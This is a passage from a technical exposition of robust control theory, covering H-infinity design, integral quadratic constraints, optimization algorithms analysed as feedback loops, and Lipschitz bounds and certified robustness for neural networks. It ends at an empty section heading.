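Zames's sensitivity problem is a special case of a more general one. The vector w contains all external inputs to the loop, such as gusts, sensor noise and reference commands. The vector z contains the signals that should stay small, usually tracking errors and control effort. The controller K computes control inputs u from measurements y. The task is to choose K so that the loop is stable and the H-infinity norm of the map from w to z is below a given level g.

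Most of the engineering judgement goes into choosing z. *The H∞ Control Problem is Solved* (Apkarian and Noll, 2017) describes a typical choice, in which a low-pass filter on the tracking error penalizes slow errors and a high-pass filter on the command penalizes rapid actuator movements, which cause fatigue. Mathematically, the filters become part of the plant.

The smallest interesting case has one state, which the controller can measure:

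x' = x + w + u, z = (x, u).

Without control, x grows exponentially. The controller u = −kx gives x' = −(k − 1)x + w, which is stable for k > 1. The amplification from w to z peaks at frequency zero, so the norm is √(1 + k²)/(k − 1). The average-cost design instead minimizes the integral of x² + u² over time after an impulse moves x to 1. This integral is (1 + k²)/(2(k − 1)). It is smallest at k = 1 + √2, or 2.41, where its value is also 2.41. This controller gives the same system as the bisection example, with norm 1.85.

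For the H-infinity design at level g, solve

1 + 2X − (1 − 1/g²)X² = 0

and set u = −Xx. This is a Riccati equation, a quadratic equation that in general has a matrix as its unknown. The average-cost design solves the same equation without the term 1/g². For g = √2 the solution is X = 2 + √6, so u = −4.45x.

| Design | k | H-infinity norm | Cost after an impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 2.41 | 1.85 | 2.41 |
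| g = 2 | 3.10 | 1.55 | 2.53 |
| g = 1.414 | 4.45 | 1.32 | 3.01 |
| g = 1.1 | 12.0 | 1.09 | 6.59 |
| g = 1.01 | 102 | 1.01 | 51.5 |

At g = 1.414, the norm falls by more than a quarter and the cost rises by a quarter. Reducing the norm further raises the cost quickly. No controller can bring the norm below 1. In terms of s, the plant's equation is (s − 1)x = w + u. At s = 1 the left side is zero, so u must equal −w, and the amplification from w to u is at least 1 by the same half-plane argument as for Zames's zeros.

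For g below 1, the Riccati equation may still have a negative solution. With g² = 0.8, for example, X = −7.46. The resulting frequency response peaks at 0.89, just below g, but the controller u = 7.46x makes the unstable plant's state grow faster. The theory therefore requires X ≥ 0.

### A game against the disturbance

The Riccati equation has an interpretation as a contest. One player picks the command u and wants the energy of z to be small. An opponent picks w and wants it to be large, but pays g² for each unit of energy spent. Differentiating Xx² and using the Riccati equation gives

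x² + u² − g²w² = (u + Xx)² − g²(w − Xx/g²)² − (Xx²)'.

The left side is the opponent's payoff at each moment. Suppose the loop starts and ends at rest. The last term then integrates to zero, so

‖z‖² − g²‖w‖² = ‖u + Xx‖² − g²‖w − Xx/g²‖².

With u = −Xx, the right side cannot be positive, so ‖z‖ ≤ g‖w‖ for every disturbance. The worst disturbance is w = Xx/g², which pushes x further away from zero.

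For g = √2 this worst disturbance is 2.22x, and the loop still settles, at the rate 1.22. If x starts at 1, the opponent's payoff, ‖z‖² − 2‖w‖², is at most 4.45, the value of X. Against the average-cost controller the payoff has no upper limit, because a constant push held long enough makes ‖z‖² about 3.41 times ‖w‖². Some reinforcement-learning researchers also train controllers against an opponent of this kind.

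The game explains a difference that Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989) stress in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*. When the full state is measured, the average-cost controller does not depend on where the disturbance enters the plant. The H-infinity controller does, because the opponent can act only at that point. As g grows, the game penalizes the opponent more heavily for using disturbance energy, and the H-infinity controller tends to the average-cost one. Calling a controller "H-infinity" therefore guarantees little unless the level g is also stated.

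### From a small norm to tolerance of error

The bound g also determines how large a modelling error the loop is guaranteed to tolerate. If the error is treated as a system that takes z as input and returns w, the small-gain theorem shows that a loop with norm below g remains stable for every such error with gain up to 1/g.

In the scalar plant, an error of this form can change both the growth rate and the actuator's strength. With the average-cost controller the limit is 1/1.85 = 0.54, and some error of exactly that size makes the loop lose stability. For example, the true plant might be x' = 1.21x + 0.5u, with slightly faster growth and an actuator at half strength. The command u = −2.41x then only cancels the growth, so x never decays. With u = −4.45x, x decays at the rate 1.02 in the same faulty plant.

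The guarantee covers only errors that enter through w and z. If the designer leaves the sensor's error out of w, the closed loop may have a small H-infinity norm and still tolerate little sensor error.

### The 1989 solution

Controllers rarely measure the whole state. Methods from 1984 could already handle the general case, but Doyle and colleagues recall that these required several Riccati equations of increasing size and produced controllers with many states. Their own solution needs two equations of the plant's size. For the plant

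x' = Ax + B1w + B2u, z = C1x + D12u, y = C2x + D21w,

with standard simplifying assumptions on the matrices, the equations are

AᵀX + XA + C1ᵀC1 + X(B1B1ᵀ/g² − B2B2ᵀ)X = 0
AY + YAᵀ + B1B1ᵀ + Y(C1ᵀC1/g² − C2ᵀC2)Y = 0.

A stabilizing controller with norm below g exists if and only if three conditions hold:

- The equation for X has a stabilizing solution with no negative eigenvalues. This says that level g is achievable when the controller sees the whole state and the disturbance.
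- The equation for Y has such a solution too. It is the corresponding condition for estimating from y.
- The largest eigenvalue of XY is below g². This coupling condition says that control and estimation can reach level g together.

When the conditions hold, explicit formulas give a controller, and a further formula gives all the others. The controller runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and corrects it with the measurements, as a Kalman filter does, but its model includes the opponent's worst disturbance. The filter estimates the command that a controller with full information would issue in the presence of that disturbance.

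Adding measurement noise to the scalar plant illustrates the coupling condition. Let y = x + w2, where w2 is a second disturbance. By symmetry Y = X, and each equation alone has a suitable solution for every g above 1. The coupling condition requires X² < g², which holds only for g above 1 + √3. Measuring x with noise therefore raises the best achievable level from 1 to about 2.73.

The LQG controller for this plant is −5.83/(s + 3.83) and gives a closed-loop norm of 5.37. The H-infinity controller designed for g = 3 is −34.4/(s + 14.3) and gives a norm of 2.99. The LQG loop stays stable if the actuator loses up to 34 per cent of its strength, and the H-infinity loop if it loses up to 59 per cent. The small-gain theorem guarantees the H-infinity loop's stability only up to a 33 per cent loss, because the guarantee must also cover errors that affect x, u and the measurement at once.

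As Doyle and colleagues expected, the coupling condition tends to fail first when g falls towards its lowest achievable value, as it does here. But *H-Infinity Norm Calculation via a State Space Formulation*, a study from Virginia Tech, contains numerical cases in which a Riccati condition fails first.

### Stopping short of the optimum

The conditions test a given g but do not give the smallest g that satisfies them. *Algorithms for H-Infinity Optimization* (Megretski, 2004) describes how the MATLAB function hinfsyn approximates it. The program starts with lower and upper limits on g, tests the three conditions at the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the smallest g, and repeats until the interval is narrow. It then builds the controller for the upper end of the final interval.

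Engineers usually want a controller slightly above the optimum anyway. At the optimum, the largest singular value from w to z is the same at every frequency, so the response never fades, even for very fast inputs. In Megretski's example, a filter K must reproduce a signal from a distorted measurement, and the error is

K(s)(1 − s)/(1 + s) − 1/(s + 1).

At s = 1 the first term vanishes, so the error there is −0.5 for every K and the norm is at least 0.5. The constant filter K = 0.5 achieves this bound, with an error of size 0.5 at all frequencies, so it is the worst-case optimum. For noise spread evenly over all frequencies, however, its average error is infinite. The filter with the lowest average error is K = 0, which ignores the measurement. Its error peaks at 1 but fades at high frequencies.

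### Bode's integral

No design method removes a limit that Hendrik Bode found for linear loops. Let L be the combined response of plant and controller and suppose it falls off at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies, as it does in most physical loops. Then a stable loop satisfies

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π(p1 + p2 + ...), integrating from 0 to ∞,

where S = 1/(1 + L) and p1, p2 and so on are the growth rates of any unstable modes in L (the real parts, if they are complex). Where feedback reduces disturbances, |S| is below 1 and the logarithm is negative. The right side is never negative, so other frequencies must make up the difference with amplification. Engineers call this the waterbed effect.

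Suppose L is stable and feedback cuts disturbances tenfold at frequencies from 0 to 1. If the loop can spread the resulting amplification evenly over frequencies from 1 to 10, disturbances there grow by a factor of 1.29. If the actuator is too slow to affect anything above frequency 2, the amplification is confined to frequencies from 1 to 2, and the factor is 10.

An unstable plant makes the integral of ln|S| over frequency positive, so amplification must outweigh attenuation. In the scalar example with noisy measurements, the growth rate is 1, so the integral equals π for any controller without unstable modes of its own. The LQG loop has |S| above 1 at every frequency, with a peak of 1.92 near frequency 0.41. The H-infinity loop for g = 3 has |S| = 0.71 at frequency zero and never exceeds 1.16, because it spreads the amplification over a much wider band. That requires faster actuators and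 sensors. H-infinity weights let the designer choose where the amplification goes, but demanding too much attenuation at every frequency raises the lowest achievable g.

### Controllers with a fixed structure

The 1989 controller has as many states as the plant, counting the filters in z as part of the plant. Apkarian and Noll give this as the reason the theory of the 1980s failed to take hold in practice. Engineers prefer simple controllers such as the PID, which adds terms proportional to the error, its integral and its rate of change. For a plant with 20 states, one measurement and one command, a full-size controller has 441 free parameters, while a PID controller has four, including the constant of the filter on its rate term.

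Restricting the controller's structure makes the problem much harder. With all 441 parameters free, a change of variables makes the problem convex, so every local optimum is global. In 1994 Pascal Gahinet and Pierre Apkarian used this to restate it as linear matrix inequalities, which are convex conditions on matrices that a computer can solve efficiently. For most practical structures, the problem is no longer convex. Apkarian and Noll cite a result by Vincent Blondel and John Tsitsiklis that even deciding whether a stabilizing controller of a given structure exists is NP-complete for several common classes.

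In 2006 Apkarian and Noll published a method that adjusts the controller's parameters directly. The H-infinity norm is a maximum over frequencies, so it has a kink and no gradient where one peak overtakes another as the parameters change. A step that lowers only the tallest peak can raise another. They therefore calculate the Clarke subdifferential, a set that combines the gradients of all the peaks tied for the maximum, and look for a direction that lowers them together. Their algorithm builds a model of the norm from linear approximations collected at earlier trial steps, and moves only as far as the model predicts the norm well.

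MATLAB has offered the method since 2010 as hinfstruct and since 2012 as systune. Its best-known use is on Rosetta, the European probe that put a lander on a comet in November 2014. After a thruster lost efficiency, Airbus engineers designed new attitude controllers with hinfstruct and uploaded them in May 2014, before the final approach.

In *The H∞ control problem is solved*, the word "solved" is the two researchers' own claim, and it has a particular meaning. In an earlier version of the paper, they say they chose to look for locally optimal controllers as the more realistic aim. A locally optimal controller is better than its neighbours, but a better one may exist elsewhere. The norm of the controller that the search returns is still a genuine bound, because it can be computed separately by bisection.

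Uncertain physical parameters, such as a mass known only to within ten per cent, complicate the design further. *Worst-case search in constrained uncertainty space for robust H-infinity synthesis* (2025) describes an established approach that tunes one controller against a list of bad parameter combinations and uses local search to add new ones. The list usually stays short, but local search can miss the worst combination. Methods with guaranteed bounds on the true worst case scale poorly because computing it is NP-hard.

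Theory has begun to explain when direct search leads to a nearly optimal controller. *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search* (2026) proves that, for controllers as large as the plant and within certain bounded sets, any point where the search has nearly stalled is nearly optimal. The result has yet to be extended to the smaller or structured controllers that engineers prefer.

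## Integral quadratic constraints

Zames's gain theorem and his passivity theorem both assume that a quadratic expression in a component's input v and output u, summed over time, is never negative. This sum is g²‖v‖² − ‖u‖² for a gain of at most g, and the sum of v·u for passivity.

In the 1970s the Soviet control theorist Vladimir Yakubovich worked with such inequalities directly and named them integral quadratic constraints, or IQCs. Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, combined his idea with Western work on multipliers in a single stability theorem. The journal version (1997) is the standard reference.

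Write v̂(jω) and û(jω) for the components of v and u at frequency ω. A component Δ satisfies the IQC defined by the matrix Φ if

∫ [v̂; û]* Φ(jω) [v̂; û] dω ≥ 0, with u = Δ(v),

for every input v of finite energy. The star marks the conjugate transpose, and Φ(jω) equals its own conjugate transpose, so the integral is a real number. Control theorists call Φ the multiplier. If it is the same at every frequency, Parseval's theorem gives the equivalent inequality in time. A gain of at most g corresponds to Φ = diag(g², −1), and passivity corresponds to Φ = [0, 1; 1, 0].

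A multiplier that varies with frequency can describe an error more precisely than a single gain bound. Suppose a designer ignores a delay θ of at most 0.1 seconds, which produces the error u(t) = v(t − θ) − v(t). At frequency ω, the error is at most 2 sin(0.05ω) times as large as the signal v up to ω = 31.4, and at most twice as large above that. The factor is 0.1 at 1 radian per second and 0.96 at 10. A single gain bound would have to be 2 at every frequency, whereas the multiplier Φ = diag(4 sin²(0.05ω), −1), with 4 as its first entry above ω = 31.4, gives a much tighter bound for slow signals.

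### The stability theorem

Consider the loop

v = Gu + f
u = Δ(v) + e,

where G is a stable linear system that does not change with time, Δ has finite gain, and e and f are disturbances. Any minus sign in the feedback belongs to G. Megretski and Rantzer's theorem has three conditions:

- For every τ from 0 to 1, the loop with τΔ in place of Δ is well-posed. This means that it has exactly one solution, which at each moment depends only on past and present disturbances.
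- For every τ from 0 to 1, τΔ satisfies the IQC defined by Φ.
- For some ε > 0, [G(jω); I]* Φ(jω) [G(jω); I] ≤ −εI at every frequency ω.

The loop is therefore stable, meaning that up to any time T, the energy of v and u is at most a fixed multiple of the energy of e and f.

The second condition makes the quadratic expression nonnegative for every signal pair that Δ can produce, and the third makes it negative for every nonzero pair that G can produce. So without disturbances, no nonzero signal of finite energy can circulate in the loop. Signals that grow forever have infinite energy, so this argument does not rule them out. The proof therefore starts at τ = 0, where the loop is open and stable, and increases τ in small steps. Megretski and Rantzer show that ‖v‖ ≤ c‖v − τGΔ(v)‖ for all v of finite energy, with the same c for every τ. A small-gain argument then extends stability from any τ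 where the loop is stable to all values less than 1/(c‖G‖‖Δ‖) away. This distance does not depend on τ, so finitely many steps reach τ = 1.

The theorem would be false if it required the constraint to hold only for Δ, and not for τΔ at every τ from 0 to 1. In the loop x(k+1) = 2u(k), u(k) = 2x(k), for example, x quadruples at every step. The multiplier diag(−1, 1) expresses that Δ's output is at least as large as its input, which is true for Δ = 2. The frequency inequality also holds, because −|G|² + 1 = −3. But τΔ violates the constraint for every τ below 1/2, so the theorem does not apply. When the upper left block of Φ has no negative eigenvalues and the lower right block no positive ones, a constraint that holds for Δ also holds for every τΔ, because the integral is concave in τ and nonnegative at τ = 0 and τ = 1.

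Two choices of Φ give the two classical theorems. With diag(g², −1), the frequency inequality is g²|G|² − 1 ≤ −ε, so G must have gain below 1/g, as in the small-gain theorem. With [0, 1; 1, 0], it is 2 Re G ≤ −ε, a passivity condition on −G. Real plants cannot meet this condition because their response fades to zero at high frequencies. Megretski and Rantzer therefore use [ε, 1; 1, −ε/γ²], where γ is the gain of Δ. Every passive Δ of gain γ satisfies this constraint. For the lag 1/(s + 1) with a negative feedback gain of 1,000 and ε = 1, the left side of the frequency inequality is −1/(1 + ω²) − 10⁻⁶, which is negative at every frequency.

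A multiplier can also switch between the passivity and small-gain theorems as frequency changes. Neither theorem alone covers the loop of 3/((s+1)(s+2)) and 13/((s+3)(s+4)), but the IQC theorem proves it stable with a multiplier that equals the passivity matrix below 1.2 radians per second and diag(1, −1) above.

### Slope-restricted functions

Many nonlinear components have no memory and a bounded slope. A function φ has slopes between 0 and 1 if raising its input never lowers its output and never raises it by more than the input rose. ReLU, tanh and a limiter are examples.

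Take two inputs, and write Δv for the difference between them and Δu for the difference between the outputs. If Δv is positive, then 0 ≤ Δu ≤ Δv, so Δu and Δv − Δu are both nonnegative. If Δv is negative, both are at most zero. In either case

Δu (Δv − Δu) ≥ 0.

Twice this expression is the quadratic form with multiplier [0, 1; 1, −2]. It carries more information than a Lipschitz constant of 1, which gives only Δv² − Δu² ≥ 0. The identity

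Δv² − Δu² = (Δv − Δu)² + 2Δu (Δv − Δu)

shows that the slope inequality implies the Lipschitz inequality. The reverse fails. The function φ(v) = −v has Lipschitz constant 1, but for it Δu (Δv − Δu) = −2Δv². The slope inequality thus excludes a reversal of sign, which a gain bound must allow for.

For slopes between α and β, the same argument gives (Δu − αΔv)(βΔv − Δu) ≥ 0, with multiplier [−2αβ, α+β; α+β, −2]. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) tightens α and β when the inputs are known to stay within an interval. For example, the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1 over all inputs, but between 0.07 and 0.42 for inputs from 1 to 2.

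### Weights

A nonnegative inequality stays nonnegative when multiplied by a nonnegative number, and a sum of such inequalities is nonnegative too. If a loop contains n nonlinear components, each with its own constraint, then

λ1 q1 + λ2 q2 + ... + λn qn ≥ 0

for any weights λi ≥ 0, where qi is the quadratic expression for component i. Proving stability requires only one choice of weights that makes the frequency inequality hold. Yakubovich called this way of combining constraints the S-procedure.

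Suppose two unknown components each have gain at most 1. The first receives 8 times the second's previous output, and the second receives 0.1 times the first's previous output. A signal that goes once round the loop grows by a factor of at most 0.8, so the loop is stable. But the linear part, taken as one block, has gain 8, and the small-gain theorem fails. With weights, the frequency inequality requires

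64λ1 − λ2 < 0 and 0.01λ2 − λ1 < 0.

Equal weights violate the first inequality, but λ1 = 1 and λ2 = 80 satisfy both. An engineer could get the same result by hand by changing the units of one signal, but finding suitable weights for hundreds of components requires a computer.

Each weight must belong to a single component, because the slope inequality can fail for the difference between two components. Suppose the first function's input changes by 1 while its output stays the same, and the second's input and output both change by 0.5. Both functions obey the slope inequality. Subtracting the second's changes from the first's gives an input difference of 0.5 and an output difference of −0.5. The expression in the slope inequality is then −0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = −0.5, but it must be nonnegative. Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) point out in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP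 Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* that an earlier result for neural networks was incorrect because it allowed weights on pairs of components.

Megretski and Rantzer also state a converse. If no nonnegative weights work, some bounded component satisfies all the listed constraints and destabilizes the loop. Proving stability then requires further constraints that describe the actual component more precisely.

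### A loop with a limiter

Megretski and Rantzer demonstrate this on the plant

P(s) = s² / (s³ + 2s² + 2s + 1)

in negative feedback with a constant k and a limiter that cuts the signal off at ±1. The question is how large k can be.

| Facts used about the limiter | Values of k proved stable |
|---|---|
| Gain at most 1 | below 1.37 |
| Graph between the lines of slope 0 and 1 (circle criterion) | below 8.12 |
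| The same, and the limiter does not change with time (Popov criterion) | below 8.90 |
| The same, and its graph is increasing and symmetric about the origin (Zames–Falb multipliers) | every k > 0 |

The facts in each row admit more multipliers than those in the row above, so the search has more to choose from. The last row uses multipliers found by George Zames and Peter Falb. They rest on the fact that the output of an increasing, symmetric function correlates at least as strongly with the present input as with the input at any other moment. The resulting multiplier is

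[0, 1 + H; 1 + H*, −2 − 2 Re H],

where H is any filter whose impulse response has a total absolute area of at most 1. For this plant, H(jω) = −1/(1 + jω) works for every k.

The weaker rows cover more loops. The bound of 1.37 also holds if the loop contains a delay of any length. For delays up to a known maximum, Megretski and Rantzer combine the Zames–Falb multiplier with one for the delay error to obtain a limit on k that depends on that maximum. Their report also lists multipliers for other common components, such as coefficients that vary slowly or periodically. *Robust stability and performance analysis based on integral quadratic constraints*, by Veenman, Scherer and Köroglu, is a longer survey.

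### From every frequency to one matrix

The frequency inequality must hold at infinitely many frequencies, and checking a grid of them could miss a narrow violation, as with the H-infinity norm. The remedy is to restate the condition as a linear matrix inequality, or LMI. An LMI requires a symmetric matrix, whose entries depend linearly on some unknown numbers (apart from constant terms), to have no negative eigenvalues. For example,

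[x, 1; 1, y] ≥ 0

holds exactly when x and y are positive and xy ≥ 1. These points form the region above a hyperbola, which is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside. Every LMI defines a convex region. Minimizing a linear function over such a region is a semidefinite program, or SDP. Here the minimum of x + y is 2, at x = y = 1. Standard algorithms solve SDPs in a time that grows only polynomially with their size.

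Let G be the discrete-time system x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), v(k) = Cx(k), and let Φ be constant. The corresponding LMI, with a symmetric matrix P as an unknown, is

[AᵀPA − P, AᵀPB; BᵀPA, BᵀPB] + [C, 0; 0, I]ᵀ Φ [C, 0; 0, I] < 0.

If some P satisfies the LMI, the frequency inequality follows. At frequency θ, the state satisfies z x̂ = Ax̂ + Bû with z = e^(jθ). When we multiply the LMI by (x̂, û)* on the left and (x̂, û) on the right, the first matrix contributes |z|² x̂*Px̂ − x̂*Px̂, which is zero because |z| = 1. The remaining terms give the frequency inequality.

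The converse is much harder to prove. By the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma, a suitable P exists if the strict inequality holds at every frequency, so finding one matrix replaces checking infinitely many conditions. If Φ is a weighted sum of known multipliers, the LMI is also linear in the weights, and a solver can search for P and the weights together. Frequency-dependent multipliers can be included if they are ratios of polynomials in the frequency, which is why Megretski and Rantzer replace the sine in the delay's multiplier with a rational upper bound. The filters that generate these multipliers add states to the system. The search covers only combinations of the multipliers the engineer lists, so a poor list can still give a conservative answer.

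P also has a time-domain interpretation through the function V(x) = xᵀPx. By the LMI, the change in V over one step plus the constraint's quadratic expression is negative. If that expression is nonnegative at each step, V must fall, so V is a Lyapunov function of the kind Sandberg found hard to construct by hand. Takaba and Willems, in *Stability of Dissipative Interconnections*, interpret the quadratic expression as the rate at which one component supplies energy to the other. Neither component can store more energy than it receives, and the total stored energy decreases.

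Some constraints hold when integrated over infinite time but may fail at a finite cut-off. Megretski and Rantzer call these constraints soft and the others hard. Under a soft constraint, V may rise for a while or even become negative, but the IQC theorem still applies.

### The leaky accumulator without a shift

Applying the small-gain theorem to the loop x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + d x(k) required a good guess of how much feedback to move into the plant. Suppose d may vary with time but stays between −1.5 and 0.05. Only one of the four shifts tried earlier, 0.9, covers this interval.

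With u = dx, the knowledge about d is the constraint (u + 1.5x)(0.05x − u) ≥ 0. Its multiplier is [0.15, −1.45; −1.45, −2]. The plant has A = B = C = 1 apart from A = 0.9, and the LMI can be scaled so that P = 1. With a weight λ on the constraint, it reads

[−0.19 + 0.15λ, 0.9 − 1.45λ; 0.9 − 1.45λ, 1 − 2λ] < 0.

For λ = 0.6 the matrix is [−0.10, 0.03; 0.03, −0.20]. Its largest eigenvalue is −0.092, so the loop is stable and x² falls by at least 9.2 per cent at each step. In the true worst case, a constant d of 0.05, x² falls by 9.75 per cent.

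The engineer supplied only the limits on d, and the solver finds λ. The off-diagonal entries of the multiplier depend on the centre of the interval. The LMI has a solution for any limits strictly between −1.9 and 0.1, which is the exact range of stability.

### Gradient descent as a feedback loop

In 2014 three researchers applied the same method to algorithms. Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, studied methods that minimize a function f by following its gradient, as most machine-learning training does. Gradient descent repeats the step

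x(k+1) = x(k) − α u(k), with u(k) = ∇f(x(k)),

where α is the step size. The left-hand equation is a linear system that adds up its inputs, and the gradient is a nonlinear component that feeds back into it. Convergence to the minimum is stability of this loop.

Lessard and colleagues assume that f is strongly convex with constant m and that its gradient has Lipschitz constant L. For a function of one variable, this means that the slope of the gradient lies between m and L. The gradient therefore satisfies the slope inequality with α = m and β = L, and a version of it holds in any number of dimensions. To prove that the distance to the minimum shrinks by at least a factor ρ at each step, one needs a weight λ ≥ 0 such that

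[1 − ρ², −α; −α, α²] + λ [−2mL, L+m; L+m, −2] ≤ 0.

For m = 1, L = 10 and α = 0.1, the values ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.01 give the matrix [−0.01, 0.01; 0.01, −0.01]. Its eigenvalues are 0 and −0.02, so the LMI holds and the distance to the minimum falls by at least 10 per cent per step. In general the smallest ρ is the larger of |1 − αm| and |1 − αL|. This rate is exact, because some quadratic function attains it. An earlier proof required f to be twice differentiable. The LMI proof does not need this assumption, and it still holds if f changes from step to step, as long as the minimum stays in the same place.

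The matrices stay this small however many variables f has. They also don't grow with the number of steps, unlike those in an earlier SDP method by Yoel Drori and Marc Teboulle. Even for more elaborate algorithms, a typical problem took less than 10 milliseconds to solve on a laptop. *The AutoLyap software suite for computer-assisted Lyapunov analyses of first-order methods* (2025) presents a tool that represents algorithms as feedback loops in the same way.

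Methods with momentum, which also use the previous step, need stronger constraints. For Nesterov's accelerated method, the slope inequality proves convergence only when L/m is below about 11.7, because the inequality also allows f to change at every step, and the method may not converge in that case. Lessard and colleagues added a constraint that links consecutive gradients, a special case of the Zames–Falb multipliers. With it, the SDP guarantees a slightly faster rate than Nesterov's own proof.

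For Polyak's heavy-ball method, tuned to be fastest on quadratic functions, the test proved convergence only up to L/m of about 18, even with the extra constraint. Failing the test does not prove that a method fails to converge, but Lessard and colleagues found a one-variable function with L/m = 25 on which heavy-ball does not always converge. The function's gradient is 25x for x below 1, x + 24 from 1 to 2, and 25x − 24 above 2. Its minimum is at 0, but from some starting points the method cycles forever through values near 0.65, −1.80 and 2.12.

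## Multiplying layer norms: the first Lipschitz bounds for neural networks

The first Lipschitz bounds for neural networks used a much simpler tool than integral quadratic constraints, the rule that the gain of a chain is at most the product of the gains of its parts. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trace the idea to the paper that named adversarial examples, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013).

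### AlexNet, layer by layer

A fully connected layer computes ReLU(Wx + b). The vector b cancels when we subtract the values of Wx + b at two inputs, and ReLU never increases a difference, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the spectral norm of W. The same holds for a convolutional layer, because sliding small grids of weights across an image is also multiplication by a matrix, though a very large one.

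Szegedy and colleagues bounded the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The right-hand column multiplies their figures.

| Layer | Bound on the layer's gain | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
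| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

With this product as the bound, a change of length 0.001 in the picture could move the scores by up to 793, far more than any realistic lead of one class over another. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out near an input.

A strict bound for the whole network would be larger. AlexNet also has contrast-normalization layers, which the product leaves out, and three pooling layers that keep the largest value in each 3-by-3 window. The windows move two steps at a time, so they overlap, and some values lie in four of them. Changing one such value can change four outputs by the same amount, which makes the change in the output twice as long as the change in the input. The product also depends on how the network was trained. Scaman and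 Virmaux got 36.2 million for AlexNet with different weights.

### A chain has no stability condition

Szegedy's group probably did not take the multiplication rule from control theory. None of their 13 references is on control theory, and the rule follows from the definition of a Lipschitz constant in two steps. Others later made the link between the fields explicit. *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), for example, uses Lyapunov theory to justify limits on spectral norms and to choose the limit for each layer.

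Only part of the control theory applies to feedforward networks, because the small-gain theorem concerns loops and a signal in these networks passes through each layer once. Two amplifiers of gain 10 in series amplify by at most 100, while the same two in a loop may amplify without limit. A chain of layers with finite gains always has a finite gain, so a network doesn't have to meet a threshold like g1 g2 < 1. Its robustness depends on how large that gain is compared with the lead that a disturbance must overcome.

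Many machine-learning researchers still aim for layers with a gain of at most 1, because the bound for a deep network is the product of its layers' gains. Ten layers of gain 2 give a bound of 1,024.

### From a bound to a certified radius

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, y the top class and L a bound on the Lipschitz constant of F. A disturbance δ of the input moves the scores by some vector Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. The lead of class y over class j changes by Δy − Δj, which is the product of Δ with a vector that has a 1 in place y, a −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so

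|Δy − Δj| ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖ ≤ √2 L ‖δ‖.

The prediction cannot change while this is smaller than the lead. The certified radius is therefore

r = (top score − second-highest score) / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give a proof along these lines.

Suppose the two highest scores are 5 and 2.2, and L = 4. Then r = 2.8/5.66 = 0.495. A disturbance of that length changes the score vector by at most 1.98. The worst change of that size lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by 1.4 each, so both end at 3.6.

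If we replace L with AlexNet's product of 793,000, a lead of 10 points certifies a radius of 0.000009. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record in one colour value is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the certificate is useless because it covers no change to such a file.

The factor √2 applies to the Euclidean norm. Brau and colleagues give the formula for other norms, and for the maximum norm the factor is 2, because every score can change by as much as L‖δ‖ at once. The bound √2 L can be tightened when the last layer is a plain matrix. If wy and wj are its rows for two classes, and Lsub bounds the Lipschitz constant of the network up to that layer, the difference between their scores changes by at most Lsub ‖wy − wj‖ ‖δ‖. This bound is never looser than the general one, and it is much tighter for classes with similar rows. Tsuzuku and colleagues used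 it in their experiments.

If the network is wrong about a picture, it remains wrong throughout the certified radius.

### Parseval networks

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that limiting the layers' spectral norms might help but, according to *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017), offered no algorithm or experiment. Cisse's group gave a reason to expect a benefit. If the loss function has Lipschitz constant λ and the network has Lipschitz constant Λ, input disturbances of length ε raise the average loss by at most λΛε. For the usual logarithmic loss, λ is at most √2.

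Their method keeps the rows of each weight matrix close to orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Such a matrix has spectral norm 1. The penalty for departing from this is

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where β sets its strength. When W has fewer rows than columns, WᵀW cannot equal I, but WWᵀ can. The two versions of the penalty differ only by a constant, so they push the weights in the same direction.

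Minimizing the penalty fully after every training step would be expensive. Cisse's group instead take one ordinary training step and follow it with a single correction,

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The correction changes every singular value σ of W to (1 + β)σ − βσ³ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. With β = 0.1, it moves a singular value of 1.5 to 1.31 and one of 0.5 to 0.54, and when σ is near 1, each correction reduces its distance from 1 by about a fifth. For large matrices, the program can apply the correction to a random selection of rows.

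Convolutional and residual layers need adjustments to keep their Lipschitz constants at most 1. A convolution with a window of width 2k + 1 copies each input value into as many as 2k + 1 windows, so Cisse's group divides the layer's output by √(2k + 1). A residual network adds a layer's output g(x) back to its input x, and the Lipschitz constants of the two terms add up. If g has constant 1, the sum may have constant 2, and twenty such blocks give a bound of about a million. Parseval networks instead take a weighted average of x and g(x), with weights learned in training, which keeps the constant at most 1.

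Cisse and colleagues report that their networks matched the best accuracy of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The networks also trained faster and resisted adversarial examples better than ordinary ones. The robustness results cover only the attacks they tried and do not certify a radius for any picture.

### Spectral normalization

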